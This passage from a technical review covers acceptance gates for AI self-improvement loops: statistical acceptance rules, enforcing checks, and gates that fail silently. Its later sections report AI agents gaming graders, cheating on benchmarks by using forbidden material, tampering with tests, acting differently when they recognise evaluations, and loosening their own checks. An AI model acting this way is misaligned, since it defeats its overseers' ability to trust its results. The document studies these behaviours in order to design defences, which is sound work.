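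Sun and colleagues' REUSE returns no scores. The developers draw an evaluation set before the loop starts and keep it separate from the development data. In each round, the proposer uses the development data and the record of past decisions to write K candidates. The gate compares each with the incumbent by a paired test, accepts the highest scorer among those that pass, and shows the proposer only which candidate it accepted, if any.

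Because the proposer knows nothing else about the evaluation set, each possible record of decisions leads to a fixed set of candidates, once one also fixes the proposer's own random choices. Sun and colleagues count the possible records and make the test strict enough to cover all of them. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances, each comparison gets an error budget of

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,K^{p+1}\,\binom{t-1}{p}}$$

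Here α is the total error risk for the run. The gate could have made *p* acceptances in $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ different ways, and another factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ divide the risk among rounds and numbers of acceptances, so the budgets sum to at most α. With α at 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every change accepted in the run is a real improvement.

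The developers split each budget equally between the paired test and a lower limit on the size of the gain. They add up these limits to get a minimum for the total improvement.

#### What the guarantee costs

The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* the share on which the candidate and the incumbent have different results. Suppose a loop tests one candidate per round on 1,000 tasks, with α at 5 percent and *d* at 10 percent. The smallest detectable gain is 3.2 points in round 1 and 5.4 points in round 10 after two acceptances. If the two versions differ on exactly 100 tasks, the candidate has to win 63 of them in round 1 and 75 in round 10. An ordinary paired test at 5 percent requires 59 in any round.

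Keeping the detectable gain at 3.2 points in round 10 would take about 2,850 tasks. With four candidates per round instead of one, the detectable gain would be 3.6 points in round 1 and 6.1 in round 10. In the fictional loop with 40 tasks and four candidates, the third rewrite would have to win all 13 tasks on which the files differ, even in the first round.

A rule of this kind needs to become stricter over time, because even yes-or-no answers reveal something about the tasks. Sun and colleagues prove this for one class of threshold rules by constructing a proposer that exploits the answers. Each of its candidates combines a small real gain with a random change that has no true value. The gate accepts those whose random change happens to suit the evaluation tasks. The proposer then combines the accepted random changes into a final candidate that scores well but is no better than the incumbent.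 Ordinary proposers do not try to do this, and Sun and colleagues note that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the evaluation set hidden. The proposer in the fictional loop reads four examples of failure, and the guarantee fails if these come from the 40 selection tasks. Developers can take the examples from separate tasks instead, as Hu and Tang did in their pre-registered runs. Their proposer learned about the selection set only from which rewrites survived. With 16 items and greedy acceptance, the final scores were still heavily inflated, so withholding scores is not enough without a strict test.

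The table shows which sources of false acceptance each rule controls over a whole run.

| Rule | Picking the best of several | Testing many times | Responding to earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if the score rose | no | no | no |
| Paired test at 5 percent | no | no | no |
| Select, then confirm | while the confirming tasks are new | no | no |
| Threshold from prior knowledge | if the estimates are right | no | no |
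| PACE | no | no | no |
| SAGE | no | no | no |
| Paired test with Bonferroni correction | yes | yes | no |
| REUSE | yes | yes | yes |

### How the rules performed

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a conventional machine-learning task, predicting the type of forest cover from map data. In each round, a Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier's settings. The researchers ran the 200-round loop 30 times for each combination of rule and evaluation-set size. They called an acceptance false if the change did not improve accuracy on 50,000 held-out examples.

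| Rule | False acceptances in 30 runs, 2,000 examples | Acceptances per run, 2,000 examples | Final gain in points, 2,000 examples | Final gain in points, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of eight | 75 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Paired test at 5 percent | 4 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Paired test with Bonferroni correction | 0 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| REUSE | 0 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

A rule that keeps a population of good versions had the highest share of false acceptances, 20.7 percent. REUSE had no false acceptances at either size. The paired test at 5 percent, which Sun and colleagues label "PACE-style", uses a fixed number of examples and lacks PACE's sequential betting.

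The difference in results between REUSE and the Bonferroni rule probably has causes besides the acceptance rules. By the formula, REUSE's test is stricter than the Bonferroni test for most of the run. Even if REUSE tests only one candidate per round, its test is more lenient only until round 19 if it has accepted nothing, and until round 5 after one acceptance. Yet with 2,000 examples, REUSE gained almost three times as much. A few early acceptances may explain part of the difference. The paper also lists a minimum result on the development data as a setting for REUSE alone, which could have filtered out weak candidates before the test.

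ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models solving school mathematics problems, with 40 reused tasks for selection and 120 others for the audit. In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful sentence, and removing it brought a large gain. Over five runs with each of two models, greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42 percent were false. PACE accepted one change per run, and it was always the real improvement. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 percentage points. On the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that this difference may be chance.

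In a second experiment, the agents' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit classed 72 to 100 percent of them as false. PACE made fewer than one change per run. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance, while the larger two showed no clear loss. Each figure comes from only three runs, and 120 audit tasks are too few to classify small changes reliably.

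An ordinary paired test did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from testing at all. The experiments also offered either one very large improvement or none, which favoured strict rules. When ZayxShawn made the planted sentence less harmful, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's greedy gate in 20 settings, using the same optimiser on five benchmarks with four language models. The regression rate, the share of solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks, was lower with SAGE in 19 settings and equal in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on a set of advanced mathematics problems, the rate was 36.5 percent with the greedy gate and zero with SAGE. SAGE also had a higher final score in every setting, by 8.7 points on average. Paired comparison without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points.

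These gains are large, but the paper reports no repeated runs or error ranges, and it does not state how many edits each gate accepted. Wang and colleagues tuned SAGE's three parameters on held-out data, while the greedy gate had none to tune. They also don't say whether they measured the regression rate on the validation tasks, where SAGE limits it directly, so the final scores are better evidence.

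#### A pre-registered comparison

In the pre-registered study described earlier, Hu and Tang also compared acceptance rules and found no benefit from stricter ones over whole runs. They ran each rule eight times on each of four combinations of model and task. An acceptance counts as harmful if it lowered accuracy on 600 held-out items. The totals and averages below combine the results from all four combinations.

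| Rule | Harmful acceptances, 16 items | Average final gain, 16 items | Harmful acceptances, 64 items | Average final gain, 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if the score rose | 19 of 69 | 7.2 | 34 of 111 | 9.3 |
| Paired test at 5 percent | 0 of 3 | 2.0 | 5 of 28 | 7.7 |
| Select, then confirm | 5 of 31 | 5.6 | 16 of 60 | 8.6 |
| Threshold from pilot runs | 15 of 50 | 5.0 | 25 of 82 | 8.1 |

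With 16 items, the paired test accepted no harmful rewrites, but it accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs. It requires at least five wins to accept a rewrite, and few rewrites win that often on 16 items. The threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95 percent interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above), so it is unlikely to have a useful advantage over greedy acceptance. Selecting and confirming ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that could be due to chance.

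The study did not test PACE, SAGE or REUSE over whole runs. Its tasks were also simpler than those in SAGE's benchmarks, where agents use tools and a bad edit may do more damage. The results still show that a rule can make individual decisions safer without improving the final system.

### Why fewer false acceptances may not raise the final score

Many false acceptances do little damage. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 examples, greedy acceptance kept 75 useless or harmful changes but ended with the same gain as REUSE. Suppose a greedy loop accepts helpful changes that add 8 points in total and false ones that subtract 1, for a net gain of 7 points. A strict loop that accepts no false changes but misses one helpful change worth 1 point also gains 7.

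Counting false acceptances doesn't measure how much harm each one does. When Hu and Tang gave greedy loops 256 items instead of 16, the number of harmful acceptances rose from 19 to 49, but the average final gain also rose, from 7.2 to 11.8 points. The loops accepted more changes overall, and the share that lowered accuracy by at least 1.8 points fell from 19 to 11 percent.

Greedy acceptance may also become stricter by itself when the tasks stay the same. An incumbent that scored high by luck sets a high standard for its successors, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. With 16 items, the gains from changes accepted after the first one were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's model predicts for new items. This fits lock-in, but the overstatement could also be smaller because later candidates share some of the incumbent's luck.

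Other evidence for lock-in is weak. In runs with 256 items, the share of rewrites that scored above the incumbent fell from 61 percent in the first round to 1.7 percent in rounds 11 to 20. The share that were better by more than 1.8 points on held-out items fell at about the same rate, from 32 to 2.3 percent. The loops may have run out of clear improvements. In a small trial with three runs, Hu and Tang drew new selection items in every round, and the final gain did not rise.

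### Using a limited number of tasks

Developers with 1,000 tasks and ten rounds could use 100 new tasks in each round to keep later candidates from adapting to old tasks. If they divide a 5 percent risk evenly among the rounds and test one candidate in each, the smallest detectable gain is about 10 points, by the same formula and with 10 percent disagreement. If they instead reuse all 1,000 tasks under REUSE, it is 5.4 points in round 10 after two acceptances. Splitting the tasks therefore raises the smallest detectable gain more than the strict error budget does. If the developers could get 1,000 new tasks for every round, it would stay at about 3.3 points.

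With only a few dozen tasks, none of these rules can reliably find gains of a few points. Adding tasks is then likely to help more than using a stricter rule, as in Hu and Tang's question-classification loops. If more tasks are too expensive, the choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. Greedy acceptance is reasonable when the developers can easily reverse a bad change and its harm would show up in the score. A strict rule makes more sense when each accepted change needs a costly review or could do lasting damage, even if the rule leaves the average score lower.

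## Enforcing the checks and noticing when they stop working

A strict acceptance rule achieves nothing if the proposer can skip a check, or if a check breaks and nobody notices.

### Telling an agent to check its work

An instruction such as "run the old tests before you submit a new file" lets the proposer decide whether to run the tests and how to interpret the results. To enforce the check, developers can have a separate process run the tests and give only that process permission to replace the file in use.

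*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows how often an instruction alone falls short in a system of AI agents that takes a dataset and writes a scientific paper about it. The agent's prompt states the rules, and a program checks each stage's output against them. If the output fails, the program tells the agent why and the agent continues working. Over 36 runs, the program refused 115 submissions, and only four runs got through both the idea stage and the experiment stage without a refusal.

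Sixty of the refusals were about which results the paper should present. In 26 runs, the agent kept a statistically non-significant analysis among the findings, although the prompt told it to set such analyses aside. Another 49 refusals were for required fields the agent had left empty. Only one was for a number that did not appear in any program's output.

These checks were for research papers, not changes to an AI system. Some are also easy to satisfy, since an agent can fill an empty field with anything. The refusals show that a capable model often breaks rules it has read, but they don't measure how much the checks improved the papers.

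*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) compared giving a coding agent a rule in its instructions with enforcing the rule in a separate step, using bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The rule was to make the smallest change that fixes the reported failure. In the enforced version, a language model also inspected each patch and sent it back if it changed too much, for up to four attempts. In most runs, including the largest, the inspector was the same model as the coding agent. On the largest sample, 191 tasks, the agent solved 50.3 percent without the rule, 50.3 percent with the rule as an instruction, and 67.0 percent with the inspection. On three smaller samples, the inspection gained 9.5, 17.7 and 22.4 percentage points over the agent without the rule, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

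The experiment supports running a check separately, but it did not test blocking, because the inspector could only ask for another attempt. A plain loop with the same inspector and no enforcement did about as well as the full system (59.7 and 60.7 percent when scored together). No version gave the agent four attempts without an inspector, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. With a much weaker coding model, inspection had no clear benefit.

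### Why a hard gate can lower a benchmark score

Blocking turns some silent failures, in which a defect gets through unnoticed, into stalls, in which work stops until a person decides. Prifti and colleagues model this trade for a job with *N* steps. The agent introduces a defect at each step with probability *p*, and *K* validators each miss a defect with probability *v*. The validators share a blind spot in a fraction *ρ* of cases, so the probability that all of them miss the defect is

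$$m=\rho v+(1-\rho)v^K$$

If they catch it, the agent tries to repair it and fails with probability *r*. The probabilities of the two outcomes are then at most

$$P_{\text{silent}}=Npm,\qquad P_{\text{stall}}=Np(1-m)r$$

In their illustration, a job has five steps, *p* is 10 percent, and three validators each miss 20 percent of defects. With *ρ* at 30 percent and *r* at 10 percent, at most 3.3 percent of jobs fail silently and 4.7 percent stall. Without enforcement, no jobs stall, but 41 percent contain a defect. The model probably overstates the contrast, because it assumes that an agent with only instructions catches none of its own defects. It also leaves out stalls caused by false rejections.

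A benchmark gives no credit for a wrong answer or a missing one. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and a gate blocks 30 of the 40 wrong answers and three of the right ones. The score falls from 60 to 57, even though the share of right answers among those that get through rises from 60 to 85 percent. Blocking an answer cannot raise such a score, and it lowers the score whenever the answer was right.

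A stall does less damage in an improvement loop because the incumbent stays in use, but the checks can still lower the loop's score. In the fictional round described at the start, the regression check rejected the rewrite that solved 25 tasks, so the new incumbent solved only 24. Developers who judge the gate by that score alone would think the check had made things worse and might remove it.

### Where the gate sits and who may change it

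The proposer should not be able to replace the incumbent until its change passes the gate. In Prifti and colleagues' system, work that passes validation receives a signed token, and the tool that carries out the next step does not run without one. Agents do not have the signing key, so they cannot make tokens themselves. Each token works once and expires at the end of the session, so the system has to validate work again after a break.

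The fictional loop could do this with file permissions. The proposer would write to a separate folder, and only the gate could copy a file into use. A rewrite that beat last week's incumbent would also have to beat this week's before the gate copied it. Enforcement of this kind takes little computing time. Prifti and colleagues measured 33 milliseconds per task, not counting the time the models need for the work and the validation.

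The gate should also score the candidate and the incumbent in the same pass. When Prifti and colleagues rescored their saved patches for the 191 tasks, the full system's result fell from 67.0 to 60.7 percent, a drop they attribute to the scoring environment. A gate that compared a new score with a stored one could mistake such a shift for a real difference.

The author of a candidate should not also approve changes to the gate. After a rejection, the author can either improve the candidate or loosen the check, and loosening the check is often easier. It also does lasting damage, because the looser check applies to every later candidate. This can happen without bad intent, since an author who overlooked a fault may believe the check is wrong. If the loop can edit its own gate, it will tend to keep edits that let more candidates through.

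Prifti and colleagues apply this separation of duties to ordinary work: agents can edit code and reviewers can merge it, but none can do both. They do not say who may change the rules. One solution is to submit each change to the gate separately and have someone with no candidate waiting approve it. That person can apply the old and new rules to the stored results of recent candidates and examine every verdict that changes. A candidate submitted together with a change to the gate should have to pass the old gate.

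The approver does not have to be a programmer. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents wrote and reviewed for an operator without formal training in software engineering. The agents could propose lessons for later sessions, but the operator had to approve them before they became permanent. She also had to approve changes before they reached production.

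### What the proposer sees, and what happens when a check cannot run

A proposer needs to be told the requirements and which one its candidate broke. It should not see the selection tasks or the expected answers, and the previous section gave statistical reasons for hiding scores too.

*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) divides feedback in roughly this way. Its system detects fake medical images using a model with fixed weights. Over 20 rounds, the model writes notes and image-analysis tools for its own later use. If a new tool crashes, the model receives the error message and has up to three attempts to repair it. It also studies its mistakes on 40 new training images per round. The system tests each proposal on those images and then on 100 others, which it uses only to decide whether to accept the proposal.

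Some checks will give no result, for example because a server fails. In an improvement loop, the safest default is to treat a missing result as a failure. The gate can retry the check and, if there is still no result, keep the incumbent and alert someone. The loop then loses at most one round if the fault is soon repaired.

Chen and Feng chose a weaker fallback. If the acceptance test appears unreliable and a retry does not help, their system ignores the test for that round and requires only a basic trial run. It relies on usage statistics to remove bad changes later. This keeps the loop going, but it makes changes easiest to accept when the test already appears unreliable.

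Work can also continue without a gate's approval. Li and colleagues list 35 experiment stages that passed OmniScientist's check but 36 complete manuscripts, so the system wrote one paper about an experiment that had not passed. They explain that this run used up its allowed steps, but they also state that no run did, so the cause is unclear.

### Exceptions and records

Some rejections will be wrong, so someone needs the authority to make exceptions. In Prifti and colleagues' system, no agent can override a blocking verdict. The system stops and shows a person which validator returned the verdict and why. Developers can cap a validator's severity so that it records problems without blocking, which is useful while they are testing it.

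Someone other than the candidate's author should grant each exception, and it should cover only one check and one candidate. Otherwise, a reasonable exception for one harmless change can permanently let later changes skip the check.

Limits on acceptance can also prevent a repair. Chen and Feng tried allowing at most two new notes per round and 12 in use. That run ended at 63.0 percent accuracy, with the detector recognising every authentic image but only 26 percent of the fakes. They blame a harmful note from the first round and the limit, which then held back the corrections. Developers should therefore be able to return to an earlier version without waiting for a new candidate to pass.

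For every decision, the log should identify the candidate, the incumbent and the version of the gate. It should also record each check's result, or that the check did not run, and any exception, why it was granted and by whom. Prifti and colleagues link each log entry cryptographically to the one before, so later edits are detectable. If a check turns out to have been broken for a month, the developers can use the log to find and retest every candidate accepted in that month. The log also shows which checks need frequent exceptions, which may mean they are rejecting good work.

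### How gates fail without a sign

A check that rejects everything is easy to notice because work stops, but one that approves everything is much harder to spot. Prifti and colleagues simulated five validators, each 70 percent accurate when working properly, under a rule that required unanimous approval. A single validator that always objected blocked all sound work. When validators approved everything instead, less than 1 percent of bad work got through until three of the five had failed this way.

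Chen and Feng's gate accepted every proposal for a day because of a five-character bug. Its rule was to accept a proposal if the number of correct answers did not fall on the 40 training images and fell by no more than one on the 100 others. The bug put the scorer's arguments in the wrong order, so the versions with and without the proposal always tied, and the rule accepts ties. The main evaluation did not reveal the bug because it used different code. A rule that required a strict gain would have rejected every proposal, which is easier to notice.

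One configuration ended at 69.5 percent accuracy with the broken gate and later reached 87.0 percent with a working one. Chen and Feng put the loss at 17.5 points, but 87.0 was the best of three runs with a working gate. The three runs averaged 79.3 percent, so the loss was probably closer to 10 points. The detector scored 79.5 percent with no changes, so running the loop with a broken gate was apparently worse than not running it. The estimate is rough because it rests on one affected run and 200 test images.

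A working test can also miss the combined effect of several changes. In another of Chen and Feng's runs, seven changes passed individually and took effect together in round 10. The detector ended up recognising 94 percent of authentic images and 72 percent of fakes, compared with 60 and 99 percent for the unchanged detector. Its overall accuracy of 83 percent did not show that it was now better at recognising authentic images than fakes. Later tests could hardly distinguish the two versions in each comparison because both scored near zero on the validation images.

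Chen and Feng responded with two safeguards. One tests all the accepted changes together and rejects the whole batch if recognition of either kind of image falls by more than 25 points. It produced no false rejections in 40 rounds. The other reruns the unchanged version and flags the acceptance test as unreliable unless the rerun reproduces at least 70 percent of the answers known to be correct. This limit is loose, since the rerun could miss nine of 32 correct answers without the test being flagged.

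Prifti and colleagues found a similar bug in their own software when they simulated four voting rules and all four gave identical results. The program was counting warnings as approvals. It is therefore worth having a separate alarm for scores that agree when they should differ.

Ferris and Bonilla found failures that were harder to notice when they interviewed the platform's operator and examined six months of project records. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. In a separate incident, a report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned results. If 60 checks should run, 50 return results and 48 pass, the pass rate calculated this way is 96 percent, although only 80 percent of the expected checks passed. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.

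The same project offers some evidence that checks written after failures can together cover a broad range of problems. Ferris and Bonilla compared its checks with 84 items from four outside sources, including lists of common software weaknesses and US rules on health data. The checks covered 69 of the items (82 percent), although nobody had consulted the sources when compiling the checks. The agents may still have known the sources from training, since all four are public. Coverage here means only that a relevant check existed, which can guarantee little, as the backup monitors show. The study also follows a single operator and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the checks reduced defects.

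### Routine tests of the gate

Developers can find most of these faults by testing the gate on a schedule and after every change to it. The simplest test is to submit a known bad candidate that the gate must reject. In the fictional loop, this could be an instruction file that tells the agent not to edit any code. The bad candidate has to take the same route as an ordinary one, up to the point where the gate would put it into use. A test that takes a different route could miss the fault, as Chen and Feng's main evaluation did.

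When a gate has several checks, each check needs its own bad example, and the developers have to read that check's result. A single candidate that should fail every check would be rejected even if only one check still worked. For the check on slow tests, the developers can reuse the six faulty patches they saved earlier, without running the agent again. Running the useless instruction file on all 40 tasks would cost about $34, so they might do that less often.

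A known good candidate shows whether the gate can still accept an improvement. Developers can create one by swapping the roles in the previous test, with the useless file as the incumbent and the current file as the candidate. The gate must then accept the current file. Testing the pair in both directions would also expose a scorer that confuses the candidate with the incumbent.

The gate should also count the checks and tasks that return results and compare the totals with a list stored elsewhere. If anything is missing, it should not accept the candidate. A scheduled audit needs an alarm that goes off when no recent result has arrived, and the alarm must not depend on the audit's scheduler.

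The last routine test is an alarm for a jump in the acceptance rate. If a gate normally accepts one candidate in five and each decision is independent, it has a 0.8 percent chance of accepting any particular three in a row. An alarm set to three in a row would go off by chance about once every 155 candidates. A lenient gate needs a longer run. Chen and Feng's system admitted 104 of 139 proposed tools, or 75 percent, and at that rate 17 acceptances in a row would be about as unlikely. Developers should compare the acceptance rate with that of recent rounds, because it often falls as improvements become harder to find.

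The table shows which tests would expose five kinds of fault.

| Fault | Known bad candidate | Known good candidate | Count of results | Jump in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores always tie, and the rule accepts ties | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scores always tie, and the rule requires a gain | no | yes | no | no |
| A check stops running, and the gate ignores it | yes | no | yes | if it used to reject many |
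| A check rejects everything | no | yes | no | no |
| A check has measured the wrong thing from the start | yes | no | no | no |

A better proposer can also raise the acceptance rate, so an alarm should pause acceptance and alert a person rather than trigger a repair. On the healthcare platform, one monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. Ferris and Bonilla call this the most consequential incident in their study.

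## Detecting and repairing checks that are being gamed

A gate can pass all its routine tests and still accept candidates that game one of its checks. Testing the gate with known bad candidates only shows that it still stops the old form of a fault. To detect gaming, developers have to examine the candidates the gate accepts and find out how they passed its checks.

### How a candidate can pass without improving

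The fictional check on slow tests misses any test that the agent has emptied. Suppose a rewrite tells the agent to keep tests short, and the agent empties some slow tests as a result. The gate stops rewrites that lead the agent to delete tests, but it accepts this one, so the check can be gamed without anyone intending it.

A proposer can also fit its candidates to the tests it has seen, for example by writing function names or answers from failed tasks into the instruction file. The agent then improves only on those tasks.

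The agent may also change a test, look for the expected answer in files or online, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

| What happens | Signs in the records | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection keeps a shortcut | One change raises scores on most tasks at once, but not under a different grader | Held-out tasks that use the same grader |
| The proposer fits the visible tests | The candidate contains names, examples or answers from the tests, and scores drop on new variants | Leaked answers in other words |
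| The agent tampers with a test or looks up the answer | Logs list edits to tests, searches for answers or access to grading files | Logs that omit some of the agent's actions |
| The agent recognises the test | The agent writes about being tested, or acts differently in real use | Reasoning that the agent does not write down |

### Large gains from a single sentence

Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains that loops with frozen weights had achieved on 12 benchmarks, using three models. The loops had produced long sets of instructions. A language model flagged the instructions that might explain each gain. The researchers checked these by hand, wrote the most likely one as a single rule, and added only this rule, usually one sentence, to the original agent. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark where the gain exceeded 3 points, the rule recovered a median of 90 percent of the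 gain.

On SpreadsheetBench, the rule was to write calculated values into cells instead of formulas. The grader released with the method read formula cells without calculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5 percent with the original instructions, 64.6 percent with those from the loop and 62.5 percent with the one rule. These scores come from 281 held-out tasks, so testing on held-out tasks doesn't protect against a faulty grader if the same grader scores them.

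Zeng and colleagues then repaired the graders on the eight benchmarks where they had found a shortcut, and rescored the same instructions. The median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the original grader accepted only a bare integer. Before any improvement, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11.5 percent with that grader and 80.3 percent with one that recognised equivalent answers, so the loop had mostly taught the model how to write down answers it could already find.

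A gain that one rule can reproduce can still be a real improvement. Nine of the 27 combinations come from three benchmarks on which the audit found no fault in the grading. One of these benchmarks, PUPA, tests whether a model protects users' private details when it sends requests to another model. The rule there was to replace such details with general descriptions, which is what the benchmark should reward. That rule recovered at least 90 percent of the gain with all three models. Developers therefore need both the repaired grader and the one-rule test to tell a shortcut from an improvement. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several articles, between 5.5 and 7.6 points of the gain remained under the repaired grader, and Zeng and colleagues traced them to better retrieval.

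### Why noisy selection finds shortcuts

When scores are noisy, a loop can reliably keep only changes with large effects, and exploiting a grading fault can have a large effect because the fault can affect most tasks at once. In the fictional loop, a single run of each file can reliably detect a lead of about seven tasks out of 40. A real improvement of 3 points adds about one task, while a shortcut that raises the score by 30 points adds 12. With the noise measured earlier, a rewrite with a true lead of one task would outscore the incumbent about 65 percent of the time, a useless rewrite 50 percent of the time, and the shortcut almost every time.

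SpreadsheetBench allows a direct comparison between an original grader and a repaired one. With the original grader, writing values instead of formulas raised the score by about 30 points, and all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano arrived at this behaviour. With the repaired grader, it still raised the score by about 6 points, because the program that recalculates the spreadsheets does not support some functions. But 6 points is only two or three of the 39 validation tasks. Only two of the 12 sets of instructions from the runs with the repaired grader kept the behaviour, although half of them stated the rule.

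Stricter acceptance rules do not help here, since the shortcut really does raise the score. They may even make the problem worse, because almost no candidates except shortcuts can pass a rule that demands a very large lead. Adding tasks doesn't remove the problem either. With 400 validation tasks, the 6-point shortcut would be worth 24 tasks, and the loop would find it as easily as a genuine improvement of the same size.

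### Agents that go around the task

When agents cheat, an evaluation's result can depend mainly on how the evaluators score the cheating. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

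METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several long tasks then had no data. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

The same choice changes the score a gate uses. Suppose an agent honestly solves 18 of 40 tasks and cheats on ten that it would otherwise fail. It scores 45 percent if the gate counts cheating as failure, 60 percent if the gate leaves those tasks out and 70 percent if it counts them as successes. Leaving them out still rewards cheating, because it removes tasks the agent would have failed. Counting them as failures is the safest rule for selection, though it can understate what the agent could have done honestly and works only when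 someone detects the cheating.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents cheat when given the chance, using ten categories of task. The instructions make clear that the agent should do its own work, but the files contain a clue that leads to forbidden material, such as another candidate's answer. Finding the clue does not count as cheating, but using it to open the material usually does. Among nine agents, the overall cheating rate ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7.

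Software engineering is the category closest to the fictional loop. Cheating there means looking for the existing fix, for instance in the project's version history. Three agents never did this, and one did it on 68 percent of tasks.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. The average rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 42 to 97 percent when it ran in a general-purpose harness instead of Meta's own. In some categories, the checker accepts only the planted material, so an agent that works honestly never passes. This probably makes cheating more common than it would be on solvable tasks. In a separate chess experiment, Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the agent no longer had to beat the best chess programs, only to show how well it played against others. GPT-6 Astra then cheated in 3 of 20 games, down from 18. A check that rejects correct work might create similar pressure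 to cheat in a development loop, which is another reason to test checks on harmless changes.

Reminders to work honestly greatly reduce cheating in some models. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions lowered GPT-6 Astra's average score for cheating from 47 to 3 percent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75 to 59 percent. Telling the agents to do their own work reduced Astra's score to 4 percent but raised Gemini's to 80 percent. A reminder takes almost no effort to add, so developers may as well include one, but the agent can ignore it.

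A low rate of cheating on planted opportunities is weak evidence of honesty, because the agent may cheat in other ways. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a preliminary test in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments with planted opportunities. The same model exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task.

### Agents that recognise a test

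An agent may also act differently when it recognises a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for grading scripts and reason about what the grader will reward. Such signs appeared in 1 to 2 percent of cases with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and in 20.6 percent with later experimental models.

OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that each generation of its models recognises tests more easily, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models notice inconsistent tool outputs, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain behaviour. Such inconsistencies can expose even simulations based on real conversations. A test may therefore seem less realistic to later models.

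The effect doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they encounter while working. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

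The agent's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. It succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8 percent when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment to see whether such beliefs cause the difference. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

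A gate could therefore reject a good candidate because the agent misunderstood a check. Stating the check's purpose might prevent this, but the agent might then behave better during the check than in ordinary work, where nobody tells it what to watch for.

In CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6 percent of the attempts in which they suspected a test of their honesty and in 62.3 percent of the others. These figures do not show that suspicion causes cheating, since agents may become suspicious mainly when they find a planted clue. When peralice added a sentence to one task identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Developers cannot apply a fixed correction for such differences, because even their direction varies between models and tests.

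### How much gaming a check can withstand

A check can still be worth running after many harmful candidates have begun to get past it. In the main example, the independent check stops 14 harmful candidates and 1.35 helpful ones out of every 100. If it costs nothing to run or maintain, it is worth keeping as long as it stops more than 1.35 harmful ones, so about 90 percent of the harmful candidates it used to stop can get past it before developers should remove it.

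The money already spent building the check does not affect this limit, but gaming makes the check take longer to pay for itself.

The limit is also lower if gaming makes faults worse. An emptied test may do more damage than a deleted one because developers take longer to notice it. If each harmful candidate that gets past the check does 1.5 times as much harm as it would have without the check, the limit falls from 90 to 60 percent.

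A check may reject fewer candidates because the proposer has stopped producing the fault or because it now produces a form that the check misses, so the drop alone does not show that candidates are gaming the check. Developers can find out which by looking for the fault in accepted candidates with another method, such as deliberately breaking the code that a slow test covers and seeing whether the test fails.

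### Repairs and their limits

#### Grading by meaning

If a grader rewards a particular form of answer, developers can grade the meaning instead. On the question-answering benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference exactly or if two language models both judged it correct. The models received only the question, the reference and the final answer, so the agent had little opportunity to influence them.

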